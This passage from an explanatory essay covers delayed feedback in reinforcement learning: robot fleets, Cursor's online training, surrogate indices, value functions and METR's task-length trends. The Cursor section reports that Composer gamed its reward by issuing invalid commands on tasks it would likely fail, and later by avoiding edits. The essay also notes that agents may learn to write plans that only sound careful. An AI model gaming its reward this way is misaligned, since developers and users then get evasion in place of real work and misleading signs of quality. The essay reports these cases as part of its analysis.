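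The work takes longer than even these short training times suggest, because a person has to put the objects back after every attempt. In one session with a cable, 200 attempts produced 104 minutes of recorded motion but took 5.2 hours. Ankile and colleagues therefore try to learn more from each attempt. They noticed that failures cluster. In one case, a quarter of the starting positions accounted for 95% of a policy's failures. Their method starts many of the next round's attempts at positions where the robot has just failed and spreads the rest over untried ones. Together with a value function that chose among possible actions, it raised final success rates on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method that used random starting positions. They keep the policy fixed during each round of 50 or 100 attempts, so that all the round's results come from the same policy.

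Bad attempts can also break things. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes naive training on real hardware as "risky and sample-inefficient". Its robots do most of their learning between rounds, from recorded attempts. Live practice comes last because tuning, resets and approvals make it the most resource-intensive stage. The better of two imitation methods averaged a 67.8% success rate across the tasks. Learning from recorded attempts raised the average to 91.8%, and after a short period of live practice the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts.

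The subscription firm also pays for its experiments. If it gives 43,200 customers a discount that loses 2 euros per customer, the experiment costs 86,400 euros. That is reasonable if the result keeps the firm from making the offer for years. But an agent that starts with no knowledge would try many far worse policies on real customers.

A fleet of robots produces more attempts per hour than a single robot. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots for eight tasks, some of which, such as brewing tea, took three to five minutes. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, and the procedure typically needs only a few hours of real practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested fleets of up to 96 robots and found that larger fleets generally learned better policies when each robot practised for the same length of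 time. On a phone-packaging task, training with all 96 raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. Some part of the system failed every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. People still reset the scenes and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded.

Both projects depended on short attempts as well as on the number of robots. In four hours, one robot can make 48 five-minute attempts in a row if resets take no time, so its policy can improve many times from earlier results. If each attempt took a year, a fleet of 96 robots would have 96 results after the first year, but each robot would need 48 years to make 48 attempts.

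### Easy to check, hard to repeat

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task suited to reinforcement learning must be "grindable" as well as have a checkable result. Grindable means that developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that they can replay. His examples of tasks that aren't grindable are building a business, winning court cases, day trading and helping a candidate win an election. Their results may take months or years. An election result is easy to check, but nobody can rerun the campaign thousands of times with small changes to find out which action won it.

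These examples fail in different ways, which Patel's single word tends to hide.

| Task | Typical wait for the result | Main difficulty in repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that tests can check | minutes to hours | little; every copy is identical |
| Day trading | a day | trades move prices, and the market changes |
| Winning a court case | months to years | nobody can argue the same case twice |
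| Winning an election | months to years | each race happens once, with new voters and issues |
| Building a business | years | competitors and customers react |

Day trading gives quick results, so the main obstacles are interference and a changing market. For lawsuits, the amount of data may not be a problem. An AI system that advised on 10,000 lawsuits at once could randomly assign two strategies and detect a rise in the win rate from 50% to 53%, which takes about 4,400 cases per group. But it would still have to wait for the verdicts before it could improve on the better strategy. If copies of the system advised both sides of each lawsuit, half of the copies would win however good their advice was.

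Patel's main evidence is that AI systems were slower to learn to use ordinary computer programs than to write code, although both tasks have checkable results. Developers can copy a software project for every agent, but they can't copy a live shopping site. The comparison suggests that repeatability matters but doesn't isolate its effect, since Patel mentions that pre-training includes much less visual material than text and that video takes up a lot of a model's memory. He expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can build accurate copies of everyday software. Copies of businesses or elections would have to include the people, and Patel regards learned simulators of that kind as much more speculative. He leaves open whether skills from repeatable tasks will carry over to these harder ones.

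In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published in Second Thoughts in 2025, the programmer Steve Newman estimated that training yields roughly one bit of learning per attempted task. That rate was workable when most tasks took seconds or minutes, but for month-long projects, he wrote, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." Toby Ord quotes the remark in his essay for Oxford AIGI.

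Taken literally, Newman's figure applies to one agent working on one project at a time. Ten thousand agents could produce up to 10,000 bits a month, but they would still allow only one fully informed revision of the policy each month, which seems to me the more serious limit. Newman's rate also holds only where something outside the agent, such as a court or a customer, determines how long the project takes. A programming project that takes a person a month may take an agent far less time, and the agent then gets its result sooner.

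Newman considers splitting a long project into short ones that developers can score separately, but he thinks this would lose important insights that accumulate over the whole project. A programmer who finishes one part also understands the whole project better, or perhaps has found a handy way to test it. Many such small insights may eventually lead her to rethink her approach. They don't accumulate if a separate agent handles each part and then forgets it.

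### A hundred rounds in eight days

The code editor Cursor shows how fast an agent can learn from real people when they respond immediately. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on these responses. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At two hours per round, 100 rounds take a little over eight days, and each round can draw on about 33 million requests.

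A simplified version of the reward gives the model 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If she accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should speak up only when $p$ is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted the ones it made at a 28% higher rate. The developers send each new version to users quickly to keep the training data from going stale.

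Patel points out that Tab can learn this way because it learns the same thing from everyone. One company's habits might also be worth learning, but a single user or company produces far too little data for this kind of training.

Rounds get longer when the agent does more before anyone responds. Composer, another Cursor product, carries out whole programming requests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users usually respond within an hour of an edit and that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each round uses billions of tokens. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background, making feedback rarer but clearer because users will judge finished work.

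Live training also exposes users to whatever the agent learns by mistake. The developers at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. If results took twelve months to arrive, a habit like this could affect a year's customers before anyone discovered it from the first results. Some of the damage from a bad edit may take just as long to appear, such as code that is harder to maintain next year, and a five-hour round can't measure that.

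### Slow attempts in the data centre

Waiting slows training even when every task runs inside a data centre. In the simplest set-up, an agent makes a batch of attempts, and training starts when the last one finishes. Suppose eight processors each handle one attempt. If seven attempts take 10 minutes and the eighth takes an hour, the processors work for 130 of 480 processor-minutes, or 27% of the time.

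This imbalance is common. In *APRIL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of language models' answers to mathematics problems ended within a few thousand tokens, but a few ran close to the limit of about 32,000. Their system therefore starts more attempts than it needs. In their experiments, it starts 512, stops when 256 have finished, and trains on those. It saves the unfinished attempts and continues them in the next step under the updated policy, a technique known as partial rollouts.

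This raised the number of tokens generated per second by 22.5% on average and by 49.5% at most. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from attempts that an earlier policy had begun, yet accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Two of the twelve comparisons account for most of that rise, and the other ten gained only about 0.4 points on average, so the safer conclusion is that mixing in these older attempts did no harm. No attempt took more than five successive versions of the policy to finish, and Zhou and colleagues leave open what would happen with staler data.

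Agents that use software add other delays. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for an agent that was learning to repair programs. An average training step took 366 seconds, and the language model's writing accounted for only 54% of that time. The average rose to 513 seconds when some of the practice environments failed to start properly, which happened about once in every ten steps in large-scale use.

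RollArt uses asynchronous training, in which each attempt proceeds at its own pace. As soon as enough attempts have finished, one group of processors trains on them while another continues with the rest. RollArt cut the time per training step by about half compared with an improved version of the ordinary method, and by about a quarter compared with two other asynchronous methods. Part of the gain comes from matching each kind of work to suitable hardware.

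To control staleness, RollArt abandons any attempt that began more than one policy version ago. A limit of two versions made learning faster at first but slightly slower later. Raising the limit further, to as many as six versions, cut the time per step by at most about 18%. In one deployment on more than 3,000 processors, the longest step took an hour and a half, and the training processors still sat idle for up to 62% of a step because too few attempts had finished.

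The waits are longer still for an agent that has to reproduce the results of a research paper. *KLong* reports that a full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which its developers considered too long for training on complete attempts. A hundred rounds of 12 hours would take 50 days. The developers instead stopped attempts after a fixed time, for example two hours, and scored whatever the agent had produced by then. Most attempts then ended at the same moment and needed grading at once, which created a new queue. The developers used the waiting time to begin attempts for the next round.

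All these systems save time by not making finished attempts wait for unfinished ones. This helps processors in the same way that monthly groups help the subscription firm, but it doesn't make a slow attempt any faster. If RollArt's agent had to wait a year for each result and still updated its policy every 366 seconds, it would go through about 86,000 versions before the first result arrived. Under the limit of one version, the system would abandon every attempt long before then. To keep any, it would have to update the policy no more than twice a year.

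## Using short-term measurements in place of the late outcome

If the subscription firm could judge its policy by something it measures after one month, 100 rounds of learning would take a little over eight years instead of 100 years. Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for a short-term measurement that stands in for a late outcome. Medical researchers have long used surrogates. A cancer trial may report whether tumours shrank, because finding out how long the patients live would take years.

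A single measurement rarely captures everything that matters later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The old records must contain the early measurements and the late outcome, but they don't have to show who got the treatment. The new experiment must contain the treatment and the same early measurements, but it can end long before the late outcome arrives. The firm would then take three steps:

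1. Use the old records to learn how the early measurements $S$ and a customer's characteristics at sign-up $X$ predict the year's profit $Y$. This prediction, $\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$, is the surrogate index.
2. Run the new experiment for a month and compute the index for every customer in it.
3. Subtract the average index of the customers without the discount from the average index of those with it.

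If the prediction is a weighted sum of the early measurements, the result is the sum of the discount's effects on those measurements, using the same weights.

The result equals the long-term treatment effect under three assumptions. One is the usual requirement that the experiment assign the treatment at random, or as good as at random given $X$. The other two are specific to surrogates:

$$\text{surrogacy: } W \perp Y \mid S, X \qquad\qquad \text{comparability: } P \perp Y \mid S, X$$

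The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", $W$ shows whether a customer in the experiment got the discount, and $P$ shows whether a customer comes from the old records or the experiment. Under surrogacy, if two customers in the experiment look the same after a month, knowing which got the discount doesn't help predict their profit for the year. Under comparability, the early measurements predict the year's profit in the experiment just as in the old records. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as forms of invariance, meaning that the relation between early and late outcomes must be the same with and without the treatment, and the same in the old data and the new.

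Surrogacy fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that the early measurements don't capture. For instance, smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't measure. Surrogacy also fails if something unrecorded influences both the early measurements and the late outcome. Neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so the firm can't use them to test surrogacy.

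### How the discount passes the short test

Recall that the discount brings in 8 euros per customer in month one and loses 10 over the next eleven. Suppose the firm's old records come from customers who paid full price. Some of them were keener readers than others, so each extra euro of profit in month one went with another 50 cents over the rest of the year. With month-one profit as the only surrogate, the index rises by 1.50 euros for each extra euro, and the predicted effect of the discount is

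$$1.5 \times 8 = +12 \text{ euros}.$$

The true effect is −2. The discount raised spending in month one but didn't make anyone more interested in reading. Among customers with the same month-one profit, those who got the discount bring in 14 euros less over the year, because they came for the price and leave when it goes up.

With this index, 225 customers per group are enough to detect the predicted gain of 12 euros. The firm would quickly get a precise estimate with the wrong sign, and adding more customers would increase the precision without correcting the sign.

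A better set of surrogates can fix this. Suppose the firm waits three months instead of one and also records who has cancelled. The discount raises early cancellations from 10% to 30% of customers, and in the old records a customer who cancelled early brought in 70 euros less than one who stayed, given the same month-one profit. If the weight on month-one profit is still 1.5, the prediction becomes $1.5 \times 8 - 0.2 \times 70 = -2$ euros, which is correct. However, the firm has to wait longer and know in advance that cancellations matter.

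### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomized trial had followed the participants for 36 quarters, or nine years. In Riverside, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period.

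Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term outcomes to imitate a short experiment. They used old records of 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. The table compares the surrogate index with a simpler estimate, the average effect on employment over the same quarters.

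| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the simple average was far too high for years. The index was close to the truth after six quarters. It was also more precise than the estimate from the full nine years, because it leaves out random variation in later outcomes that can't be predicted from the early measurements. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in the standard error. The reduction is a little larger if calculated from the rounded figures in their results, 0.6 points against 1.0 to 1.2.

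Someone running the trial in real time would not have known to stop at six quarters, since the index was badly wrong after one. Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could check the assumptions. After six quarters, being in the programme no longer helped to predict long-term employment once they accounted for the surrogates, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed the test, because the employment rate in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same early records, a statistically significant gap. This may have done little harm, because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels when we subtract the control group's average from the treated group's.

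Researchers can learn very little from the early data without the assumptions. If surrogacy might fail in any way at all, six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers build a public library of which surrogates have matched long-term results for each kind of programme. Six quarters of employment data might then be enough to evaluate the next job-training scheme, but not a school reform.

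### Nine long trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran the same kind of test on nine randomized trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The trials followed people for 5 to 20 years and tested treatments including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. They hid the late outcomes, predicted them from earlier survey rounds with five methods, and compared the resulting effect estimates with the real effects.

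All five methods underestimated the treatment effect on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome. The average true effect was only 0.105, so the surrogate estimates were often little more than half that size. Their standard errors were about half as large as those of estimates from the real outcomes (52% on average for the method the study introduces).

Missing surrogates can explain the direction of the error. If deworming raises adult income through both schooling and social skills, but the surveys cover only schooling, the index misses the gain that comes through social skills. Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction step, noting that predicted outcomes lay much closer to the average than real ones. This is weaker evidence, because any good prediction of a noisy outcome varies less than the outcome does. The same pattern would appear even if the surrogates captured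 the whole effect.

The index's accuracy in predicting individual outcomes had no clear relation to its error on the treatment effect. This makes sense, because a measurement that the treatment doesn't change can still be an excellent predictor of income. Longer gaps between the surrogates and the outcome didn't significantly increase the error either, but with nine trials the test could easily have missed a real difference.

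The trials favoured the method in two ways. Bernard and colleagues trained the prediction on each trial's own control group, so the old and new data came from the same people, place and time. Researchers also tend to run ten-year follow-ups when the early results were good and seemed likely to last. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This works if the effects that the surrogates miss go in the same direction as the ones they capture. For the discount, the missed effects go in the opposite direction, so the "lower bound" of +12 euros is 14 euros too high.

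Online platforms have far more experiments to compare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. The participants also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same measure. That estimate did badly for GAIN, but GAIN's simple average did at least have the right sign, and the platforms mostly judge a surrogate by whether it leads to the right decision.

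The participants listed pricing, aggressive charging in games and changes to content quality among the exceptions. Even when short-term and long-term effects have the same sign, their sizes can differ greatly. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

### New treatments and repeated ones

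A firm often wants to test a new treatment, which its old records can't contain. The surrogate index can handle this, but Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues (2021) show in *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* how its estimate becomes too high when the old records contain other treatments that the firm gave repeatedly.

Suppose an incentive, such as free training in how to use a product, raises a customer's activity by one unit. Half of any activity carries over to the next month, and each unit brings in 10 euros a month. Over two months the incentive is worth $10 + 5 = 15$ euros. But suppose the firm's sales staff used to give more incentives to active customers, with 0.4 extra incentives in month two for each extra unit of activity in month one. Those incentives brought in another 4 euros. An index fitted to the old records counts this money as an effect of the activity in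 month one, so it values a unit of activity at 19 euros. Any new treatment that raises activity will look 27% more valuable than it is.

Battocchi and colleagues first estimate what the later incentives contributed and subtract it from the old outcomes. They then fit the index to what is left, which is the profit the firm would have made with no further incentives. In simulated data modelled on a large company's real investments in its customers, the ordinary index substantially overestimated the effects, while the adjusted index was about as accurate as using the late outcomes themselves. The adjusted index worked equally well for a treatment missing from the old records. The adjustment requires records of everything that influenced both the later incentives and the outcomes.

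### Treatments that continue

A surrogate can capture the later effects of a treatment that has ended. If the treatment continues after the surrogates are measured, it keeps affecting the outcome in ways that early measurements can't capture. Tran and colleagues proved that the surrogate index then estimates the effect of a shorter treatment that stops when the surrogates are measured.

Suppose that each month of a lower price strengthens customers' reading habits enough to add 1 euro to monthly profit, even after allowing for the lower price, and that any such gain fades by 10% a month. The firm measures the gain after one month and uses full-price records to project it over the year:

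$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots + 0.9^{11} = 7.2 \text{ euros}.$$

This is correct for a price cut that lasts one month. If the cut lasts all year, every month adds a new gain to what remains of the earlier ones, and the total is about 55 euros.

Tran and colleagues instead use offline reinforcement learning and estimate the effect as a difference of Q-values, with the treatment continuing for as long as the firm plans. They learn how customers move between states from the short experiment alone, so they need no old records, but those patterns have to persist after the experiment ends.

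In a simulated video-streaming service, Tran and colleagues varied the length of the treatment from 1 period to 120 and gave each method two periods of data. Their estimates matched the true effect at every length, while the surrogate index kept giving the effect of a one-period treatment. In a sepsis simulator, the results were similar for patients who got both ventilation and antibiotics. The surrogate index did well for ventilation alone, but only because the effect was close to zero at every treatment length.

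These simulations mostly satisfied the method's assumptions by design. When Tran and colleagues hid a part of the state that drove later revenue, their estimates became severely biased, understating the effect. At the subscription firm, the hidden part could be whether a customer has a habit of reading over breakfast.

### Value functions are surrogates too

Reinforcement learning agents were using surrogates long before economists proposed the surrogate index. In temporal-difference learning, the value of the next state stands in for the rest of the episode:

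$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s') \mid s,a\,\right].$$

The surrogate index method corresponds closely to this one, since it also averages a prediction of the late outcome over what is known shortly after the action.

| Surrogate index | Temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|
| early measurements | reward and next state |
| surrogate index $\mu$ | value function $V^\pi$ |
| surrogacy | the future depends on the past only through the current state |
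| comparability | the environment and the later policy are the same as in the training data |

The economists fit $\mu$ to complete outcomes, whereas the agent fits $V^\pi$ partly to its own estimates, so its errors can build up from one estimate to the next.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, make the connection explicit with the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click on any version go to the same checkout page. Suppose 1,000 people see each version, 5% click, and 4% of those buy. Each version then produces about 50 clicks but only two sales, so its measured sales rate is typically off by about 70%. The shop can instead estimate the purchase rate at checkout from all 5,000 clicks across the versions, then multiply it by each version's click rate. This reduces the typical error to about 15%.

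Using clicks in place of sales gives biased results if people who click on different versions of a page go on to buy at different rates. For example, a page that hides the price may get the most clicks but the fewest sales per click, and the shop would still rank it first.

The gain in precision can be much larger over a long horizon. Cheikhi and Russo simulated episodes of 120 steps, with five possible states at each step. Temporal-difference learning reduced the mean squared error about 5-fold for the value of a starting state, and up to 100-fold for the difference between two starting states. Episodes that start differently soon pass through the same states, and the value estimates they share from then on cancel in the difference. The benefit disappears if episodes rarely share a state. Adding more history to the state makes surrogacy more believable but leaves fewer shared states. For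 a language-model agent whose state is everything it has read and written, surrogacy is most believable and shared states are rarest.

The correspondence also explains why repeated and continuing treatments cause trouble. A value function is specific to the policy followed afterwards. In the sales staff example, the ordinary index is the value function of the old policy, which gives active customers extra incentives, while the adjusted index is the value function of a policy that gives no more incentives. For the year-long price cut, the firm needed the value function of a policy that keeps the price low, but it could only estimate the one for full price from its records.

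Developers of language-model agents sometimes train a process reward model, which scores each step of an attempt. If the model learned to predict success from the work so far, its score is a value function and needs the same assumptions. If it learned from people's ratings of individual steps, its score is still a surrogate, but its link to the final result depends on the raters' judgement.

### What happens when an agent optimises the surrogate

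Yang and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions above, the policy with the highest surrogate index is also the best policy for the late outcome. They also give a weaker condition for choosing between two actions. For every type of customer, the effect on the index must have the same sign as the effect on the outcome. The index can then lead to the right choices even if it is wrong about the size of every effect. Even this condition fails for the discount when month-one profit is the only surrogate.

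An experimenter testing one treatment needs the condition to hold only for that treatment, but an agent searching for the best action needs it to hold for every action it might find. Suppose the firm's agent considers 1,000 ideas. The index is right for 990 of them, and their effects lie between −3 and +3 euros. The other ten resemble the discount, with an index of +12 and a true effect of −2. If the firm checks the index on ideas drawn at random, it will find the index correct 99% of the time. But an agent that picks the idea with the highest index will always pick one of the ten for which the index is wrong.

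The Netflix figure of 95% comes from changes that people proposed for many different reasons, so it is weaker evidence about changes that a program selected because they scored well on the surrogate.

In an example from Athey and colleagues, the old records come from informative advertisements, so people who click are interested in the product and often buy it. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no such interest, so clicks stop predicting purchases. Adding time spent on the website as another surrogate reduces the error, because clickbait is less likely to increase that time. The same problem occurs in schools when teachers teach to the test.

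According to Sigerson and colleagues, Facebook saw something similar over a longer period when it gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality filters. The biggest effects came from switching off the filters against clickbait and low-quality pages full of advertisements. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. An agent rewarded for users' activity at one month would have removed the filters.

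Refitting the index to newer data may not reveal such a failure. Suppose the agent gives the discount to half of all customers, and a year later the firm refits the index to everyone's records. Each extra euro of profit in month one now predicts 1.47 euros over the year instead of 1.50, and the discount still appears to gain nearly 12 euros. The slope barely changes because nearly all the variation in month-one profit comes from differences between customers, and those differences still predict the year's profit. The firm sees the problem only if it compares customers with and without the discount.

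Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment for either finding or checking surrogates. A check can require far fewer customers than a full measurement of the effect. The firm needs 43,200 customers per group to detect a loss of 2 euros, but fewer than 1,000 per group to discover that a predicted gain of 12 euros is 14 euros too high. The firm still has to follow them for the full year, and by then the agent may have switched to a different offer.

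## How language-model agents handle long tasks without long-term feedback

Despite these difficulties, language-model agents keep getting better at long tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's chart of the longest tasks that agents can finish. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. The agents can't have learned this from years of feedback on their own projects, because the models are only months old.

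### What METR measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. For most of its original tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to try them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. An agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

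An agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a task that would take a person a week can give a result the same day. Suppose an agent finishes such a task in six hours and automatic tests grade it within minutes. A developer could then run 100 rounds of training in about 25 days. The same number of rounds would take 100 years for the subscription firm's discount decision, which takes a minute to make but a year to evaluate.

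The growth rate of agents' task lengths is better established than the lengths. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for those are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make an agent's task length 2.3 times too high or too low, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the human times are twice too high, for example, correcting them halves every agent's task length but doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

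Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all about equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this plateau doesn't explain the recent growth.

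### Judgement and everyday work

Kinniment and colleagues also gave the models tasks that no program can grade. In one, a model designs a new test of AI systems, and METR's researchers decide whether they could use it. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But the test designs have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a growth rate.

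Both tasks lack a clear answer, but a researcher can judge the work quickly, for example by reading a proposed test the same day. By contrast, it may take a year to see whether a chosen research direction led anywhere. The results therefore show that models do worse when their work can't be scored automatically, but they provide little evidence about how well models foresee late effects.

Agents also do worse on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents' performance on research work inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference software, the programs that run a finished model. A lack of checkable results probably doesn't explain that difference, because developers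 can test inference software too.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with METR's chart, using the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on the chart are 33 times as long as the tasks that agents handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Faisal puts the companies' figures at about 16 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code would finish the same work sooner. Naam also has to convert scores on a general index of AI capability into METR's task lengths, which adds error. Still, these two effects would have to be very large to explain a factor of 30.

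OpenAI's figures also suggest that length isn't the main obstacle. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, an agent that finishes 46% of three-hour tasks would finish 80% of 52-minute tasks. The reported length for 80% success is only 16 minutes, so if the two figures cover similar tasks, agents must fail at many short ones for reasons other than accumulated mistakes. METR found a similar pattern in GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

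### Planning beyond the training tasks

An agent can learn about late effects that other people have already observed. The text used in pre-training includes follow-up studies, company histories and complaints about software that became impossible to maintain. From this text, a language model can learn that customers who come for a low price often leave when the price goes up. Suppose the agent uses this knowledge to estimate the discount's effect at −2 euros, with a standard deviation of 4. That estimate is as informative as a year-long experiment with 1,350 customers per group, and the agent has it on the first day, but it leaves a 31% chance that the discount makes money. Written accounts also share the faults of other old records, and people may write more about successes than about failures.

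An accurate model of single steps can also help an agent with long tasks if the rules stay the same. An agent that knows what each command does to a folder of files can work out what 200 commands will do, even if it never practised a sequence that long. Prediction errors build up over the sequence, as they do in a learned simulator, but in programming the agent can run the code after each change and replace its prediction with the real result.

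Such checks let an agent finish much longer tasks. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The subscription firm could similarly watch for cancellations and withdraw its offer in month three instead of month twelve, though it would still lose money on three months of customers.

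Developers can also reward good reasoning without waiting for the outcome. For example, a reviewer who has seen discounts fail can mark down a plan that ignores cancellations. The agent quickly learns from the reviewer's years of experience, but it also picks up any mistaken beliefs the reviewer holds. It may also learn to write plans that only sound careful. And if reviewers disagree about a new kind of action, reading more plans won't settle the disagreement.

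Finally, an agent can learn during the task from what it has already tried. The results stay in the text the model reads before its next action, so the agent can use them without any change to the network. This only works if some results arrive before the task ends.

### Small gains on every step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tiny improvements on single steps can produce large gains on long tasks. They turn around the earlier formula $q^H$, in which $q$ is the reliability per step and any mistake means failure, to find the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate $s$:

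$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln q}.$$

When $s$ is 0.5 and $q$ is close to 1, the task length is about $0.69/(1-q)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The tenfold yearly growth on METR's chart would require per-step accuracy to rise from 99% to 99.9%. On a test with one-step questions, that would be a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

Agents can achieve high reliability only on much shorter tasks. According to a note for METR by one of the original study's main authors, some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. By the formula above, an agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time reaches 98% only on tasks of about 70 minutes. If agents also fail at short tasks for other reasons, as the OpenAI figures suggest, the actual length is even shorter.

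Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan anything or know any facts. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

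Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the text mattered. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, perhaps because a model trained to produce likely continuations of a text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Errors in the history also lowered the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

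Those reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. At a 50% success rate, the last two figures correspond to constant error rates of about 0.16% and 0.03% per step, so an error rate 0.13 percentage points lower lets a model complete a task about five times longer.

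This may explain much of the progress on software tasks, where an agent often knows what to do and has to keep doing it correctly. It doesn't help an agent estimate an unknown late effect. An agent that adds up 2,100 numbers without a mistake will still get the wrong total if one of them is a bad guess about cancellations in month ten.

### When a longer task looks different

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, skills learned on short puzzles often carried over to longer ones. But *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* reports that skills learned on short workflows mostly didn't carry over to longer ones, and a further experiment in that study shows why.

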